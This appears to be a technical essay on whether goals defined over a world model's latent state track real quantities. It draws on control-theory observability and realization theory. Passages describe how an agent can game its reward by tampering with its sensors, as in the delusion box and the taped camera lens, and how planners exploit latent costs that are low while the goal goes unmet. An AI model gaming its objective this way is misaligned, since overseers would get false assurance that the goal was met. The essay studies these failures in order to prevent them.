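# Can objectives defined over an agent's learned latent state be trusted?

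## What is a goal over latent state, and why define one?

A world model is a learned program that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change when the agent acts. Robots and game-playing agents use one to try out actions in simulation before taking them. Predicting every pixel of the next camera image takes a lot of computation, so many current designs compress the image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predict only how that list will change. A simulated future then contains predicted latent states but no physical measurements, and often no images, so designers write the agent's goal as a function of the latent states. The goal can be a reward to maximize, a penalty to minimize or a limit to stay under. The designers care about what happens in the world, but they have to specify it using numbers whose meaning nobody chose.

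A kitchen robot might have to avoid overheating a pan with a camera as its only sensor. Roboticists have tried a similar task with a real pan. A few terms describe this robot and all systems like it.

| Term | Meaning | The kitchen robot |
|---|---|---|
| World state, s | The actual condition of the environment, to which the agent has no direct access | The pan's temperature, the burner setting, where everything stands |
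| Observation, o = g(s) | What the sensors report | A camera image |
| Encoder, h | The learned map from observations, or their history, to the latent state | A neural network that takes in images |
| Latent state, z = h(o) | The learned summary from which the agent predicts and plans | Say, 512 numbers |
| Learned dynamics, f | The map from a latent state and an action to the next latent state | What the 512 numbers become if the robot turns up the gas |
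| Goal quantity, q(s) | The real quantity that the designers want the goal to refer to | The temperature of the pan's surface |
| Readout, r | A function that computes an estimate of the goal quantity from z | A small network that outputs degrees |
| Latent objective, U(z) | A reward, cost or constraint computed from z | A penalty whenever r(z) exceeds 250 °C |

The encoder and the learned dynamics together make up the world model. One more term matters a good deal. The fiber of a latent state z is the set of all world states that the encoder maps to z:

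F(z) = { s : h(g(s)) = z }

An empty cast-iron pan looks the same to an ordinary camera at 120 °C and at 280 °C. If everything else in the kitchen matches, the two situations produce the same image and therefore the same z, so they lie in the same fiber. Any penalty computed from z is then the same for both. An encoder that takes in the last ten minutes of images may be able to distinguish them, because a pan that has stood over a flame for eight of those minutes is probably hot.

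### Goals on the world, goals on observations

Ideally, the goal would be defined over the world state itself, but this is impossible for an agent that has only sensors, as Hibbard conceded in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). A goal defined over observations, such as "no image may show smoke", is easy to compute and needs no model. However, an agent in the world can usually act on its own sensors, so it could meet this goal by putting tape over the lens, even if there is smoke.

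In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau turned this worry into a formal argument. They put a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent. The box is a function d from observations to observations, which the agent writes as part of each action. The agent then receives d(o) in place of the observation o.

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent observes a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let m < 1 be the average reward it expects without the box. Programming the box to output a reward of 1 forever is worth at least p, while leaving the box alone is worth at most p·m + (1 − p). Programming the box is therefore better whenever p > 1/(2 − m). For example, an agent that expects half the maximum reward without the box will use it once p exceeds 2/3. Ring and Orseau assume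 that exploration has already raised p above the required threshold.

Ring and Orseau argue the same for agents with two other aims. An agent that seeks a goal defined on observations can have the box play back the shortest sequence that satisfies the goal, and an agent that seeks correct predictions can use the box to make its own input trivially predictable. Only an agent built to maximize knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, since the box's output gives it no new information. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems, and their agents are too idealized to be computable. The core of the argument depends little on that idealization. If utility depends on o alone and the agent can set o, then the agent makes no error when it maximizes utility by setting o.

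### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard proposed to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers the most probable model M of its environment from the history H of its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the internal states of that model:

u(H) = Σ P(Z | H, M) · u_M(H, Z)

The sum runs over the possible histories Z of the model's internal states. This means the agent averages over everything that might be happening beyond what its sensors show, weighting each possibility by its probability given the evidence.

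A toy world shows why this changes the agent's behaviour. Three hidden bits follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The sensors show two of the bits. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, and it can overwrite its own sensors at any time. Overwriting them gains nothing, because the score does not depend on what the sensors show. It also lowers expected utility, because the agent no longer notices deviations from the cycle and its estimate of the hidden bit decays towards chance. So the agent leaves the sensors alone. In a second example, the target bit is directly visible and the agent must guess it one step ahead. The bit is predictable on three steps out of four and random on the fourth, so an agent that keeps watching gets 0.875 per step in the long run, while one that blinds itself gets 0.5.

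The same reasoning applies to the kitchen. A robot whose model represents both the pan and the lens will predict that taping over the lens leaves the pan just as hot and removes the information needed to keep it cool. This is a real but limited fix for the problem Ring and Orseau raised. Hibbard gives two worked examples but no theorem about a wide class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on having something left to learn. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors.

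The larger problem is that u_M is a function of the internal states of a model that does not exist yet when the designers write the goal. Hibbard has the designers supply specifications (text, pictures, or anything else that identifies what they mean) and assumes an algorithm that matches these to structures in the learned model. In the toy world, the specification is "the variable that no sensor shows", and exactly one variable fits. A more realistic specification in the paper is that John Smith is healthy. Hibbard grants that a specification may match nothing in the model, or several things, and that the match may change as the agent keeps learning.

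The proposal also needs the model to be accurate. In a short follow-up, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answered that inaccurate models cause much simpler failures anyway. For example, someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. That is a fair answer for gross errors, but it does not cover a model that predicts well and still has no identifiable part that represents John Smith's health.

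Hibbard's toy models also keep the sensors and the world in separate variables, a separation that isn't built into a neural network's latent state. A temperature readout fitted to ordinary kitchen images might well output "cool" for the latent state of a taped lens. An agent with a goal defined on that readout could then meet it by taping the lens, which is the delusion box problem again, now in the latent state instead of the observations.

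### How current systems build latent objectives

Engineers now routinely compute goals from learned models, for a more mundane reason than delusion. Prediction in latent space lets a planner evaluate many action sequences without reconstructing images, as *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) notes.

The most ambitious proposal is the architecture for autonomous agents in LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module encodes the current observation. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the latent states z[1], …, z[T] that would follow, and a cost module computes the total C(z[1]) + … + C(z[T]). The actor adjusts the actions to lower this total, for instance by following gradients back through the world model, then executes the first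 action and repeats the process. C combines an intrinsic cost with a trainable critic that predicts future intrinsic cost.

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable, to prevent the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. Some of the terms he suggests, such as force overloads and low energy reserves, are things a robot can measure directly. Others, such as finding people's pain unpleasant, have no dedicated sensor, so the cost module would have to compute them from the latent state. But the encoder and the world model can keep learning, which changes what the latent state represents, so the goal can change even if the cost function stays fixed.

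A simpler method is to supply a photograph of the desired outcome. The encoder turns it into a latent state z_g, and the planner scores each plan by the distance between z_g and the latent state that the plan should lead to. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot version that uses a frozen pretrained video encoder and a dynamics model trained on under 62 hours of robot-arm video, with no reward labels. The planner samples action sequences, keeps the ones with the smallest distance, samples again around those, and after several rounds executes the first action of the resulting sequence. On arms in two labs that do not appear in the training data, this brought the gripper to within 4 cm of its goal position. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes planning towards a goal image as a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a controller.

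Nobody names the goal quantity in this recipe, so distance in latent space has to measure how far the world still is from the photographed scene, and sometimes it does not. Mylonas and Spyropoulos tested a ball that must roll through a doorway to reach a goal in the next room. When the ball is just across the wall from the goal, the scene looks nearly right, so the latent cost can be low even though the route is long. Planning with plain latent distance succeeded in 54% of 50 test cases. They then trained a small adapter that transforms latent states before the planner compares them, and success rose to 98% with the same encoder and dynamics. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the straight path, successes rose from 4 to 22. The adapter learned from the order of observations along the agent's own attempts, without true path lengths. Although it trained on only one layout, it also improved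 the ordering of positions in layouts with the wall and doorway moved, from 71.9% to 85.8% agreement with the true shortest paths, which suggests it had not just memorized the training layout. The latent state therefore contained useful information about the route that plain distance did not capture.

A distance can also be zero at the goal yet mislead a planner on the way there. Liu and colleagues prove this with positions on the curve (x, x²) and a goal at x = 2. An agent at x = −1 that takes its five largest permitted steps forward raises its squared distance to the goal from 18 to about 20.5, so a planner that looks five steps ahead never moves, even with perfect predictions. One planner's mean success rate with frozen world models on four benchmark tasks rose from 9.2% to 59.8% when it aimed at nearby images from recorded routes instead of the final goal image.

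Dreamer agents learn their objective from recorded rewards. A reward head, a small network on top of the world model, predicts reward from the model's internal representation. In Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), the head learns from a fixed dataset of Minecraft play. The policy then trains entirely on simulated play, where the head's output is the only reward. The resulting agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from offline data, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

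*Dream to Remember* (2026) rewards a robot policy using a classifier that predicts from a simulated latent state whether the robot has finished the task. The predicted class is the reward. The paper does not train such a reward for a second world model because it considers that model too inaccurate to optimize a policy inside it.

### What it takes to trust one

All of these objectives are functions of z that stand in for something in the world. For U(z) to deserve trust as a stand-in for q(s), three things have to be true:

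1. The goal quantity q is constant on every fiber.
2. The designers know the function r for which r(z) = q(s).
3. Both still hold in the states to which the agent steers, and after the world model changes.

Without constancy on fibers, no readout can be exact. Suppose that r(h(g(s))) = q(s) for every s, and take two states s₁ and s₂ in the same fiber, so that h(g(s₁)) = h(g(s₂)). Then

q(s₁) = r(h(g(s₁))) = r(h(g(s₂))) = q(s₂).

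A readout gives one number for the whole fiber, so if q differs by Δ between two states in it, the readout is off by at least Δ/2 for one of them. If the iron pan could be at either 120 °C or 280 °C, the best compromise is 200 °C, which is off by 80 °C in both cases.

The error can be unbounded. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that drive the latent state to zero while the physical state grows without limit along a direction that the encoder discards. An objective that rewards a latent state near zero would give such a run the highest score.

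Real encoders seldom merge two states exactly, so in practice the issue is whether the latent state is precise enough for the task. In *Supervise What Decides Success*, Hara and Suzuki (2026) used a linear readout to estimate the position of a robot's hand from the latent state, with a median error of 3.2 cm. The task, stacking cubes, allows an error of only 2 cm. The position may still have been in the latent state, since a nonlinear readout might have done better, but a simple function could not recover it as precisely as the task requires.

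If q is constant on fibers, then an exact readout r exists, where r(z) is the value q takes throughout the fiber of z, but constancy alone doesn't determine which function r is. Someone could label a few hundred kitchen scenes using a thermometer and fit a readout that works well on similar scenes. If those scenes all came from cooking below 200 °C, a robot rewarded for a fast sear will steer toward hotter pans, where nobody has checked the fit. The search for a good plan can itself lead to states where the readout is unchecked. In a block-pushing task, *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) maps a region of actions with low latent cost whose predicted end state, once decoded, does not match the goal. A planner that minimizes only latent cost can settle there.

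Retraining can break the link without changing the robot's behaviour. A new encoder may use the same 512 numbers differently, so that r, though unchanged, no longer computes temperature. Alignment researchers study the general problem, called ontology identification, of finding what a goal refers to inside a model that learned its own concepts and may change them.

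## Can the sensors determine the quantity the goal refers to?

An encoder receives only the sensor readings and the agent's own actions. If two world states would produce the same readings forever, whatever the agent did, every encoder maps them to the same latent state. A goal quantity that differs between them then fails the first requirement, however the encoder is trained. Control theorists worked out in the 1960s when this happens for systems with known equations.

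The simplest case is a linear system that moves in steps. Control theory writes the world state as x, a list of n numbers, the action as u and the observation as y:

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t]

y[t] = C x[t]

A, B and C are fixed matrices. Take a cart on a straight track, with position p and velocity v. In each step the position grows by the velocity, and the velocity grows by the force that the agent applies:

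p[t+1] = p[t] + v[t]

v[t+1] = v[t] + u[t]

So A has the rows [1 1] and [0 1], and the force acts only on v.

### The rank test

The agent knows its own actions, so it can subtract their effect from the readings. The remainder depends only on the starting state:

y[0] = C x[0]

y[1] − (effect of u[0]) = CA x[0]

y[2] − (effect of u[0] and u[1]) = CA² x[0]

These are simultaneous linear equations in n unknowns. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix O. The equations have a unique solution exactly when O has rank n, meaning n independent rows, and the system is then called observable. Terms beyond CAⁿ⁻¹ are unnecessary because the rank stops growing after at most n readings. Once a new reading adds no independent row, multiplying by A carries the same dependence forward to all later readings.

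If the rank falls short of n, some directions in the state space leave no trace in the readings. They make up the unobservable subspace:

N = { d : Cd = CAd = CA²d = … = 0 }

Two starting states that differ by a vector d in N give identical readings at every step, under any sequence of actions. The matrix A maps N into itself, so the difference stays in N, where the sensors can't detect it.

With a position sensor on the cart, C = [1 0] and CA = [1 1], which are independent, so the rank is 2. If the cart coasts and the sensor reads 3 m and then 5 m one step later, the velocity is 2 m per step. With a velocity sensor instead, C and CA are both [0 1], so the rank is 1. N then contains the shifts in position, which are the multiples of (1, 0). If two carts coast at the same velocity, one starting at 2 m and the other at 50 m, their velocity readings will always be the same.

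### What a goal needs

The cart with a velocity sensor fails the rank test, but that may not matter for the goal. Suppose the goal quantity is linear, q = w·x for some vector of weights w. The data determine q if and only if w·d = 0 for every d in N. Fernando (2026) gives a short proof in *Unified Eigenvalue–Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems*. If w·d ≠ 0 for some d in N, then x and x + d produce the same data but different values of q. Conversely, if two states produce the same data, their difference lies in N, so they have the same value of q. When the data determine q, the system is called functionally observable with respect to q. This holds if and only if adding w to O as an extra row leaves the rank unchanged.

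If an ideal encoder kept everything in the history, the fiber through x would be x + N. So functional observability is the linear version of the requirement that q be constant on each fiber.

With the velocity sensor, the agent can enforce a speed limit from its data because the limit has w = (0, 1), which is orthogonal to (1, 0), the direction the sensor can't detect. A limit on how far along the track the cart may go has w = (1, 0), so the agent can't enforce it from the same data. Adding up the velocities gives the cart's distance from its starting point, which helps only if somebody tells the agent where the cart started.

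Kalman introduced observability in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, and from the start he defined it for linear functions of the state, which he called costates. A system is completely observable if all its costates are observable. He also pointed out that one can't sensibly call individual states observable, because matching states to costates depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

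The condition also gives the readout. If w is a combination of the rows of O, the same combination of the corrected readings equals w·x. For the position sensor, (0, 1) is [1 1] minus [1 0], so the velocity is the second corrected reading minus the first. Anyone who knows A, B and C can therefore meet the second requirement, knowing r, whenever the first is met. For a trained network, r can't be derived this way, and the network may also discard information that the sensors supply.

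In a large system, observing only q can take much less hardware than observing everything. Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, describe a system of ten variables with sensors on two of them. The rank is 9, so the data don't determine the full state, but they do determine the one variable of interest, and an estimator with two internal variables can track it. The paper also gives a test that needs only a diagram of which variables influence which. If the target variable influences its own next value and a chain of influence leads from it to some sensor, the data determine the target for almost all strengths of the influences. The cart fits this pattern, since velocity influences position but position influences only itself. In an epidemic model, the same method uses data from areas with plenty of testing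 to infer the share of people infected in areas with little.

An agent can affect a quantity that its sensors don't reveal. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) splits every linear system into four parts, according to whether the inputs affect them and whether the outputs reveal them. Its example is an electrical network with a coil and a capacitor, in which the applied voltage drives the sum of two internal variables while the measured current reveals only their difference. Likewise, the agent can change the position of the velocity-sensing cart but can't sense it. If the agent drives the cart off the end of the track, the readings will be the same as if the track had continued.

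### Hidden errors that fade and hidden errors that stay

The temperature of the iron pan is unobservable because no camera image shows it, but a robot can still estimate it if the error in its guess shrinks over time without any measurement. Suppose that each minute the pan keeps 80% of its excess over room temperature and gains a known amount of heat from the burner. If a robot starts with a guess 160 °C too low and runs this rule forward, its error shrinks to 17 °C after ten minutes and to less than 2 °C after twenty.

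A system is detectable if this holds for everything in N, so that Aᵗd tends to zero for every hidden difference d. The Popov–Belevitch–Hautus (PBH) test, named after three control theorists, checks for it one growth factor at a time. For a number λ, form the matrix

[ λI − A ]

[ C ]

and compute its rank. The rank is below n exactly when some nonzero d satisfies both Ad = λd and Cd = 0. Such a d is a hidden mode, a pattern that gets multiplied by λ at each step and never affects a reading. If N contains anything at all, it contains a mode of this kind, because A maps N into itself and so has an eigenvector there (possibly with complex entries). The system is therefore observable if the rank is n for every λ, and detectable if the rank is n for every λ of size 1 or more.

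For the cart with a velocity sensor, the test fails at λ = 1. The hidden mode is a shift in position, so a robot that starts out 3 m wrong about its position is still 3 m wrong an hour later. With λ = 1.1, an unnoticed error of 1 mm would grow to almost 14 m in a hundred steps. With λ = 0.8, the error would die out, but a safety limit could be broken before then, since the pan can burn in the first ten minutes.

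A second problem is that no sensor reading ever corrects the estimate of a hidden quantity, so the estimate converges to the true value only if the model is right. If the burner delivers 10% more heat than the robot's model assumes, the pan settles 10% further above room temperature than the robot estimates.

For a goal, only the hidden modes that affect q matter. A simple adaptation of the PBH test adds w as another row and checks that the rank does not rise for any λ. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, warn that this test can fail when A is not diagonalizable, and the cart's A is not. Even with the cart's sensor disconnected, so that C = 0, the test passes velocity as observable. At λ = 1 the matrix λI − A already contains the row [0 −1], so adding w = (0, 1) leaves the rank at 1. For any other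 λ the rank is already 2. The test fails here because it examines only eigenvectors, and the cart's only eigenvector is a change of position. Fernando's version is valid for every linear system because it also examines generalized eigenvectors, the directions that repeated application of λI − A sends to zero. It correctly classifies the disconnected cart's velocity as unobservable.

So far we have assumed that the agent knows every force on the system, but some forces go unmeasured, such as a person bumping into a cart. In *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, Darouach (2026) gives a criterion for when a linear function of the state can be recovered despite unmeasured disturbances, including ones that also corrupt the sensors. In one of his examples, a disturbance moves three state variables together and shifts a sensor by just enough to cancel the change,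 so all readings stay at zero while all three variables are nonzero. By his criterion, the readings still determine the difference between any two of the variables. They don't reveal the common value, though it decays in this example.

### Systems in which the agent's actions matter

Cameras and robot arms are nonlinear. *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (Hermann and Krener, 1977) defines observability for nonlinear systems. Two states are indistinguishable if every permitted sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both, and a system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. *On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (Kravaris, 2025) uses a corresponding condition for a goal quantity q in systems without inputs, requiring that states with the same outputs over time have the same q.

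The rank test has a local version for nonlinear systems. It replaces C, CA, CA² and so on with the gradients, with respect to the state, of the sensor reading and its successive time derivatives. Hermann and Krener prove that if n of these gradients are independent at some state, the sensor readings can distinguish that state from all its near neighbours. Kravaris shows that if the goal quantity q is a smooth function of the readings and their time derivatives, then the gradient of q must be a combination of their gradients. In a linear system, this means w must be a combination of the rows of O.

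The rank condition guarantees only that the sensors can distinguish a state from others near it. In one of Hermann and Krener's examples, the input directly turns an angle x, and the sensors report cos x and sin x. The rank condition holds everywhere, yet x and x + 2π always give identical readings. A robot with these sensors can pursue the goal of facing north, but it cannot obey a rule against winding its power cable more than twice around its base unless it knows how the cable was wound at the start and has counted the turns since.

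Nonlinear systems also differ in what the agent's actions can reveal. In a linear system, an action shifts the readings by the same amount whatever the state, so if one sequence of actions separates two states, every sequence does. Hermann and Krener note that this fails in general. Put a load on the cart so that its total mass m is unknown:

v[t+1] = v[t] + u[t]/m

While the cart coasts, the sensors give the same readings whether the total mass is 1 kg or 50 kg. A single push with a force of 10 changes the velocity by 10 if the mass is 1 kg and by 0.2 if it is 50 kg. An agent that must stay under a weight limit can therefore find out whether it is over the limit only by pushing.

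The mass is observable in Hermann and Krener's sense because some input reveals it, but the definition doesn't require the agent to choose that input. The kitchen may also be observable in principle, but if the agent tapes over the camera lens, as in the first section, all kitchens look alike. A goal quantity can therefore be observable by this definition and still stay hidden under the actions the agent actually takes.

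### Noise, and quantities that barely show

With noisy sensors, the data and assumptions about the noise and the starting state determine a probability distribution over q rather than a single value. Kalman covered this case in a 1960 paper, where he sought the estimate of each linear function of the state with the smallest expected squared error. A limit on q then has to be probabilistic, for example that q has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 250 °C.

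Suppose the cart's position sensor has independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm. Velocity computed from two readings has an error of about 1.4 cm per step. Fitting a line through ten readings, after correcting for the known forces, reduces the error to 0.11 cm per step. More readings reduce it further because velocity is observable.

For an unobservable quantity, the width of the distribution depends on the agent's prior assumptions. If carts in the training data nearly always started at the left end of the track, a network with only a velocity sensor could learn to output accurate positions. But it would be relying on that starting position, so its estimates would be wrong if a cart started in the middle. Testing the network on similar data would not reveal this problem.

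Between hidden and visible lies a wide range that a rank test cannot register. Kalman closed his 1960 paper by asking whether observability could be a numeric quantity rather than an abstract property. The observability Gramian comes close to one. For T readings it is

W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + … + (CAᵀ⁻¹)ᵀ(CAᵀ⁻¹)

where the T in the last exponent, T − 1, is the number of readings less one, and every other superscript ᵀ means transpose.

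For any direction d, the number dᵀWd is the total squared difference between the readings from two starting states that differ by d. It is zero if the difference doesn't change the readings and small if it changes them only slightly. When W is invertible and each reading has an independent error of standard deviation σ, the best estimate of w·x[0] from the readings alone has variance σ² wᵀW⁻¹w.

Suppose the cart's velocity sensor has a slight fault and reports v + 0.01p. Now C = [0.01 1] and CA = [0.01 1.01]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart's full state, including position, is formally observable. But with a sensor error of 1 mm per step, the position computed from two readings has a standard error of 14 m, which is too large to keep the cart on a 10 m track. A hundred readings would cut the error in the starting position to about 5 cm, provided that only known forces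 have moved the cart and the coefficient really is 0.01.

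## Do models that predict equally well agree about the hidden state?

Two models of the same cart can predict every sensor reading perfectly and still have different latent states. A limit written for one model's latent state may therefore restrict something different when applied to the other's. Engineers usually judge a world model by how well it predicts sensor readings, which would not reveal this difference. For linear systems, realization theory establishes exactly how far two models with identical predictions can differ.

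A realization is a state-space model, with matrices A, B and C, that reproduces a given input-output behaviour. The usual way to record the behaviour is to start from rest, with every state variable at zero, give one push of size 1 and write down the readings that follow:

CB, CAB, CA²B, CA³B, …

This sequence is the impulse response. If a linear system starts from rest, its readings after any series of pushes are a sum of scaled and delayed copies of the impulse response, so two models with the same impulse response predict the same readings. For the cart with a position sensor, the impulse response is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the push first changes only the velocity and the cart then moves 1 m per step.

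In his 1963 paper, Kalman asked which system could have produced a given impulse response. He called the state "an abstract quantity". Inputs and outputs have a concrete physical meaning, but whoever writes the model chooses the coordinates of the state.

### From readings to a model

In 1966, Ho and Kalman published an algorithm that builds a model from the impulse response alone. It starts by arranging the readings in a grid in which each row is the previous one shifted by one step, called a Hankel matrix:

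[0 1 2]

[1 2 3]

[2 3 4]

The columns list the readings from now on if the push happened one, two or three steps ago. The third row is twice the second minus the first, and larger grids follow the same pattern, so the rank is 2. The rank of the infinite grid is the smallest number of state variables a model of the behaviour can have. *Minimal state-space realization in linear system theory* (De Schutter, 2000) traces this result to several independent discoverers. We can therefore tell from the readings alone that the cart needs two state variables.

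That conclusion assumes the pattern continues. Tether (1970) studied what a finite record determines, and De Schutter notes that later readings may raise the rank again even after it has stopped growing. If a push on the cart also caused an echo fifty steps later, the first ten readings would not show it.

The next step is to factor the grid. For two state variables the top-left block is enough, so let H have the rows [0 1] and [1 2]. Any two-variable model of the cart splits H into a product OR, where O has the rows C and CA, and R has the columns B and AB. The algorithm runs this backwards. It finds some factorization of H and reads a model off it. One possibility is

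O with rows [1 0] and [1 1], R with rows [0 1] and [1 1].

The first row of O gives C = (1, 0), and the first column of R gives B = (0, 1). Shifting the readings in H by one step gives a matrix H⁺ with rows [1 2] and [2 3]. Since H⁺ = OAR, A = O⁻¹H⁺R⁻¹, which has rows [1 1] and [0 1]. Together, A, B and C form the original cart model, with position and velocity as coordinates.

It came out so neatly only because of the choice of O and R. For any invertible matrix T,

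H = OR = (OT⁻¹)(TR),

so OT⁻¹ and TR are an equally good pair of factors. The laziest choice takes the identity matrix as the first factor and H itself as the second. The resulting model has the same B and C, but its A has the rows [0 1] and [−1 2], and its second coordinate is p + v, the position one step from now if nobody pushes.

De Schutter points out that Ho and Kalman did not prescribe a particular factorization. A common choice today is the singular value decomposition, which is numerically reliable. It gives the coordinates 0.84p + 0.59v and 0.84p − 0.59v (up to sign) for the two-by-two grid, and 0.62p + 0.80v and 0.62p − 0.80v for the three-by-three grid. Each coordinate mixes position and velocity, in proportions that depend on how many readings the engineer put in the grid.

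### What this does to a goal

Changing the factorization amounts to describing the same state in new coordinates, z = Tx. The matrices become

A′ = TAT⁻¹, B′ = TB, C′ = CT⁻¹,

and the impulse response stays the same, because each T⁻¹ cancels a T:

C′A′ᵏB′ = CT⁻¹ · TAᵏT⁻¹ · TB = CAᵏB.

Let T have the rows [1 1] and [0 1]. The new model has the same A as before, with B′ = (1, 1) and C′ = (1, −1), and it predicts exactly the same readings. Suppose somebody wants to keep the cart within the first 10 m of track and writes the rule "first coordinate at most 10". This rule limits p in the original model but p + v in the new one. In the new model, it therefore rejects a cart at 8 m with a velocity of 3, which is inside the 10 m limit, and accepts a cart at 12 m with a velocity of −3, which is outside it.

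Other choices of T have worse effects. Swapping the two coordinates turns the rule into a speed limit that allows the cart to be anywhere. Reversing both signs makes the rule require p to be at least −10, so the cart may go any distance to the right. In general, any nonzero list of weights w can be the first row of an invertible T, so every nonzero linear function of the cart's state is the first coordinate of some perfect predictor.

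Kalman also built two models of a larger system with four inputs and three outputs. The first, built with a method from Gilbert's *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (1963), had nine state variables and a diagonal A. For the second, he wrote down an eleven-variable model and removed two redundant variables, which left nine variables and an A that was not diagonal. The two models' impulse responses agreed to at least four significant digits.

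Engineers can remove the arbitrariness by convention. Some algorithms force certain entries of the matrices to be 0 or 1, which leaves only one permissible T. Two teams that follow the same convention will then get the same coordinates, so they can reuse a goal from one model in the other. But the convention only fixes the form of the matrices, so somebody still has to work out what the coordinates mean.

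### Why minimal models can differ in no other way

A model is minimal if no other model of the same behaviour has fewer state variables. It is controllable if the inputs can bring the system from rest to any state, which holds when B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B together have rank n. By Kalman's theorem, a model is minimal exactly when it is both observable and controllable, and any two minimal models of the same behaviour differ only by an invertible T.

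The cart with a velocity sensor illustrates why a minimal model has to be observable. Its impulse response is 1, 1, 1, …, so every entry of the Hankel matrix is 1 and the rank is 1. The minimal model has a single state variable, the velocity:

z[t+1] = z[t] + u[t], y[t] = z[t].

It predicts every reading perfectly and doesn't represent position at all.

A tilted track illustrates controllability. The cart gains an extra velocity s at every step, and no push changes s. Starting from rest means s = 0, so the impulse response is the same as on a level track, and a minimal model of it has no variable for the tilt. But s can be inferred from a recording made on a tilted track, because the cart speeds up when nobody pushes it. A model fitted to recordings that start away from rest therefore has to include the whole observable part of the system, even what the agent cannot influence.

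Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese prove both parts in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* for systems that change in discrete steps. If a model isn't observable or isn't controllable, removing the unobservable or uncontrollable part leaves a smaller model with the same impulse response, so the original model was not minimal. Conversely, if a model with n variables is observable and controllable, then O and R both have rank n, and so does their product H. A model with fewer than n variables can't produce the same H, because its factors would have rank less than n.

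Now take two minimal models of the same behaviour, so that OR = O′R′. The columns of O′ are independent, so some matrix L satisfies LO′ = I. Let T = LO. Then

TR = LOR = LO′R′ = R′.

Both R and R′ have rank n, so T is invertible. Substituting R′ = TR into OR = O′R′ and cancelling R, whose rows are independent, gives O = O′T. Comparing the first columns of R and R′ gives B′ = TB, and comparing the first rows of O and O′ gives C′ = CT⁻¹. The shifted grids are also equal, so OAR = O′A′R′, and the same substitutions give TA = A′T. Hence A′ = TAT⁻¹, and the two models differ only in their coordinates.

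The algebra works because an observable model predicts a different future from each state. If two models always agree about the future, then whenever the first is in state x, the second must be in the one state z that gives the same predictions. Because the models are linear, a matrix maps x to z. This matrix has n² entries, so for a linear model with 512 state variables, the readings leave 262,144 numbers undetermined.

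Kalman compared his theorem with one that Moore had proved for finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states. Moore showed that if every state of such a machine can lead to every other, then the smallest machine that no experiment can distinguish from it is unique except for the names of its states. Those names are arbitrary, like the coordinates of a linear model.

In systems whose matrices change over time, T can change too, and then even stability can depend on the coordinates. Kalman noted that one realization of an impulse response may be stable and another unstable. Suppose a quantity grows by 10% per step when left alone, and the latent coordinate is that quantity divided by 1.2ᵗ. The coordinate shrinks by about 8% per step while the quantity grows without limit. The predictions remain perfect because the output matrix multiplies the coordinate by 1.2ᵗ. A fixed limit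 on the coordinate would therefore not keep the quantity bounded.

### Models that predict almost equally well

Trained models never match exactly, so it matters whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly equal states up to T. For linear systems they do, but the guarantee weakens for any part of the state that has little effect on the readings. Oymak and Ozay (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory*, estimate the impulse response from one noisy recording with random inputs and then apply the Ho-Kalman algorithm. They prove that the resulting model is close to a particular minimal model of the true system, up to a rotation or reflection. Their bound on the error in A grows as the Hankel matrix's smallest nonzero singular value, which typically measures the weakest part of the system, shrinks. All else equal, quartering that value makes the bound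 eight times as large.

Because the algorithm determines the matrices only up to a rotation of the hidden state, Oymak and Ozay compared the input-output behaviour of the estimated and true systems in their experiments. This is a sensible way to test predictions, but it cannot detect a goal defined on the wrong coordinate of the hidden state.

Engineers often deliberately remove weak parts of a model. A standard method for noisy data keeps the large singular values of the Hankel matrix and discards the rest. This reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, but the model may no longer represent something the designers care about, such as a slow gas leak in a kitchen that the robot observes only through a camera.

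The 2025 paper *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two neural networks can both come arbitrarily close to the best possible likelihood, a standard measure of predictive fit, and still have dissimilar internal representations. It suggests that larger networks may nonetheless tend towards similar representations because of how they learn rather than how well they fit.

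### Coordinates that refer to nothing

So far the models have been minimal, but training a network doesn't normally enforce this. Dahleh and colleagues point out that one can always add unobservable or uncontrollable parts to a model without changing its input-output behaviour. For example, give the cart model a third coordinate,

w[t+1] = 0.9w[t] + 5u[t],

and let the predicted position ignore it. The predictions are as good as before, and they would be equally good with any other numbers in place of 0.9 and 5. Nothing on the cart or the track corresponds to w. It is a fading record of the agent's own pushes, and a penalty on it would merely discourage certain patterns of pushing.

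The data do not determine such parts. Kalman observed that they depend on the method used to derive the equations. In a neural network, they could depend on the random initial weights.

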